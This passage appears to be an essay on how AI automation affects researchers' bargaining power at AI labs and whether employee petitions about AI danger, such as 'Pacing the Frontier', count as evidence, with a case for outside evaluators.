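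Employees worry most about AI taking over the research. A researcher who had recently left a leading AI company told CNN, in the report Slashdot quotes, that self-improving AI might "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power" because models could replace many of them. Others said this was a reason to speak up immediately. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's software, and some of the 132 engineers Anthropic surveyed in 2025 already feared for their jobs, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.

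Whether automation weakens employees' bargaining power depends on whether the AI can work without them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally productive researchers and 30 threaten to leave. If people do all the work, losing those 30 would reduce output by 30%. If AI does 80% of the work unaided, output would fall by only 6%. But if each researcher directs a team of AI agents that can't do useful work alone, the laboratory would still lose 30% of its output, and 30% of a larger total, because the agents make everyone more productive. Partial automation could therefore increase researchers' bargaining power until the systems can work without their direction.

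The companies were still in that intermediate stage in 2026. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees when it published its survey in late 2025 and more than 5,500 by July 2026, according to the LinkedIn estimate. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* (2026) reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worked more than 90 hours a week during major projects, which suggests the models could not yet do the work without them. But fewer and fewer people may hold this power. A company that needs only 50 researchers can pay each of them very well, and it has fewer people who might notice a problem or leave over one.

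Mowshowitz thought that AI employees would probably lose their leverage over time and should organise while they had it. If so, they would do better to ask for lasting protections than for a single decision. A company can quickly restart a paused training run, and Google deleted its weapons promise. Contracts that guarantee access for outside evaluators, or laws that protect people who talk to those evaluators, would be harder to undo after the employees had lost their influence.

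### Popularity and truth

A petition shows how many people agree with a statement, not whether it is true. Colleagues share sources, friends and employers, and some sign because people they admire have signed. If 300 engineers sign because each has seen a different test fail, a firm has 300 pieces of evidence, but it has only one if they have all read the same report. Much of the support for "Pacing the Frontier" followed a single break-in, so the number of signers is weaker evidence about the danger than it might seem.

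Organisers can also get more signatures by claiming less. Mowshowitz reprints a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Soares complained that the petition was "softpedaling" the danger and wanted it to state that society might need to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz shared his view of the danger but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers. A petition with many signatures may therefore express only the mildest version of what its signers believe.

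The objection is right that the number of people who share a view shouldn't settle a factual question, but a firm can reasonably use that number to decide which questions to investigate first. People who work on a system know things about it that outsiders don't, and when hundreds of them share a worry, checking it is usually worth the effort. The petition's signers also asked only for preparation, which is sensible even if the danger is fairly unlikely. However, a firm that listened only to large groups would miss a warning from a single engineer who had seen a test result that nobody else had read.

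In November 2026, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models had become too powerful to release safely, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and relayed in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026). We can't tell from two dozen sources how many of their colleagues agree, and even a vote of the whole staff wouldn't establish whether the models are safe. The companies could check by letting outside evaluators test the models before release, and they could publish the reasons for their decision whether or not most of the staff turned out to be right.
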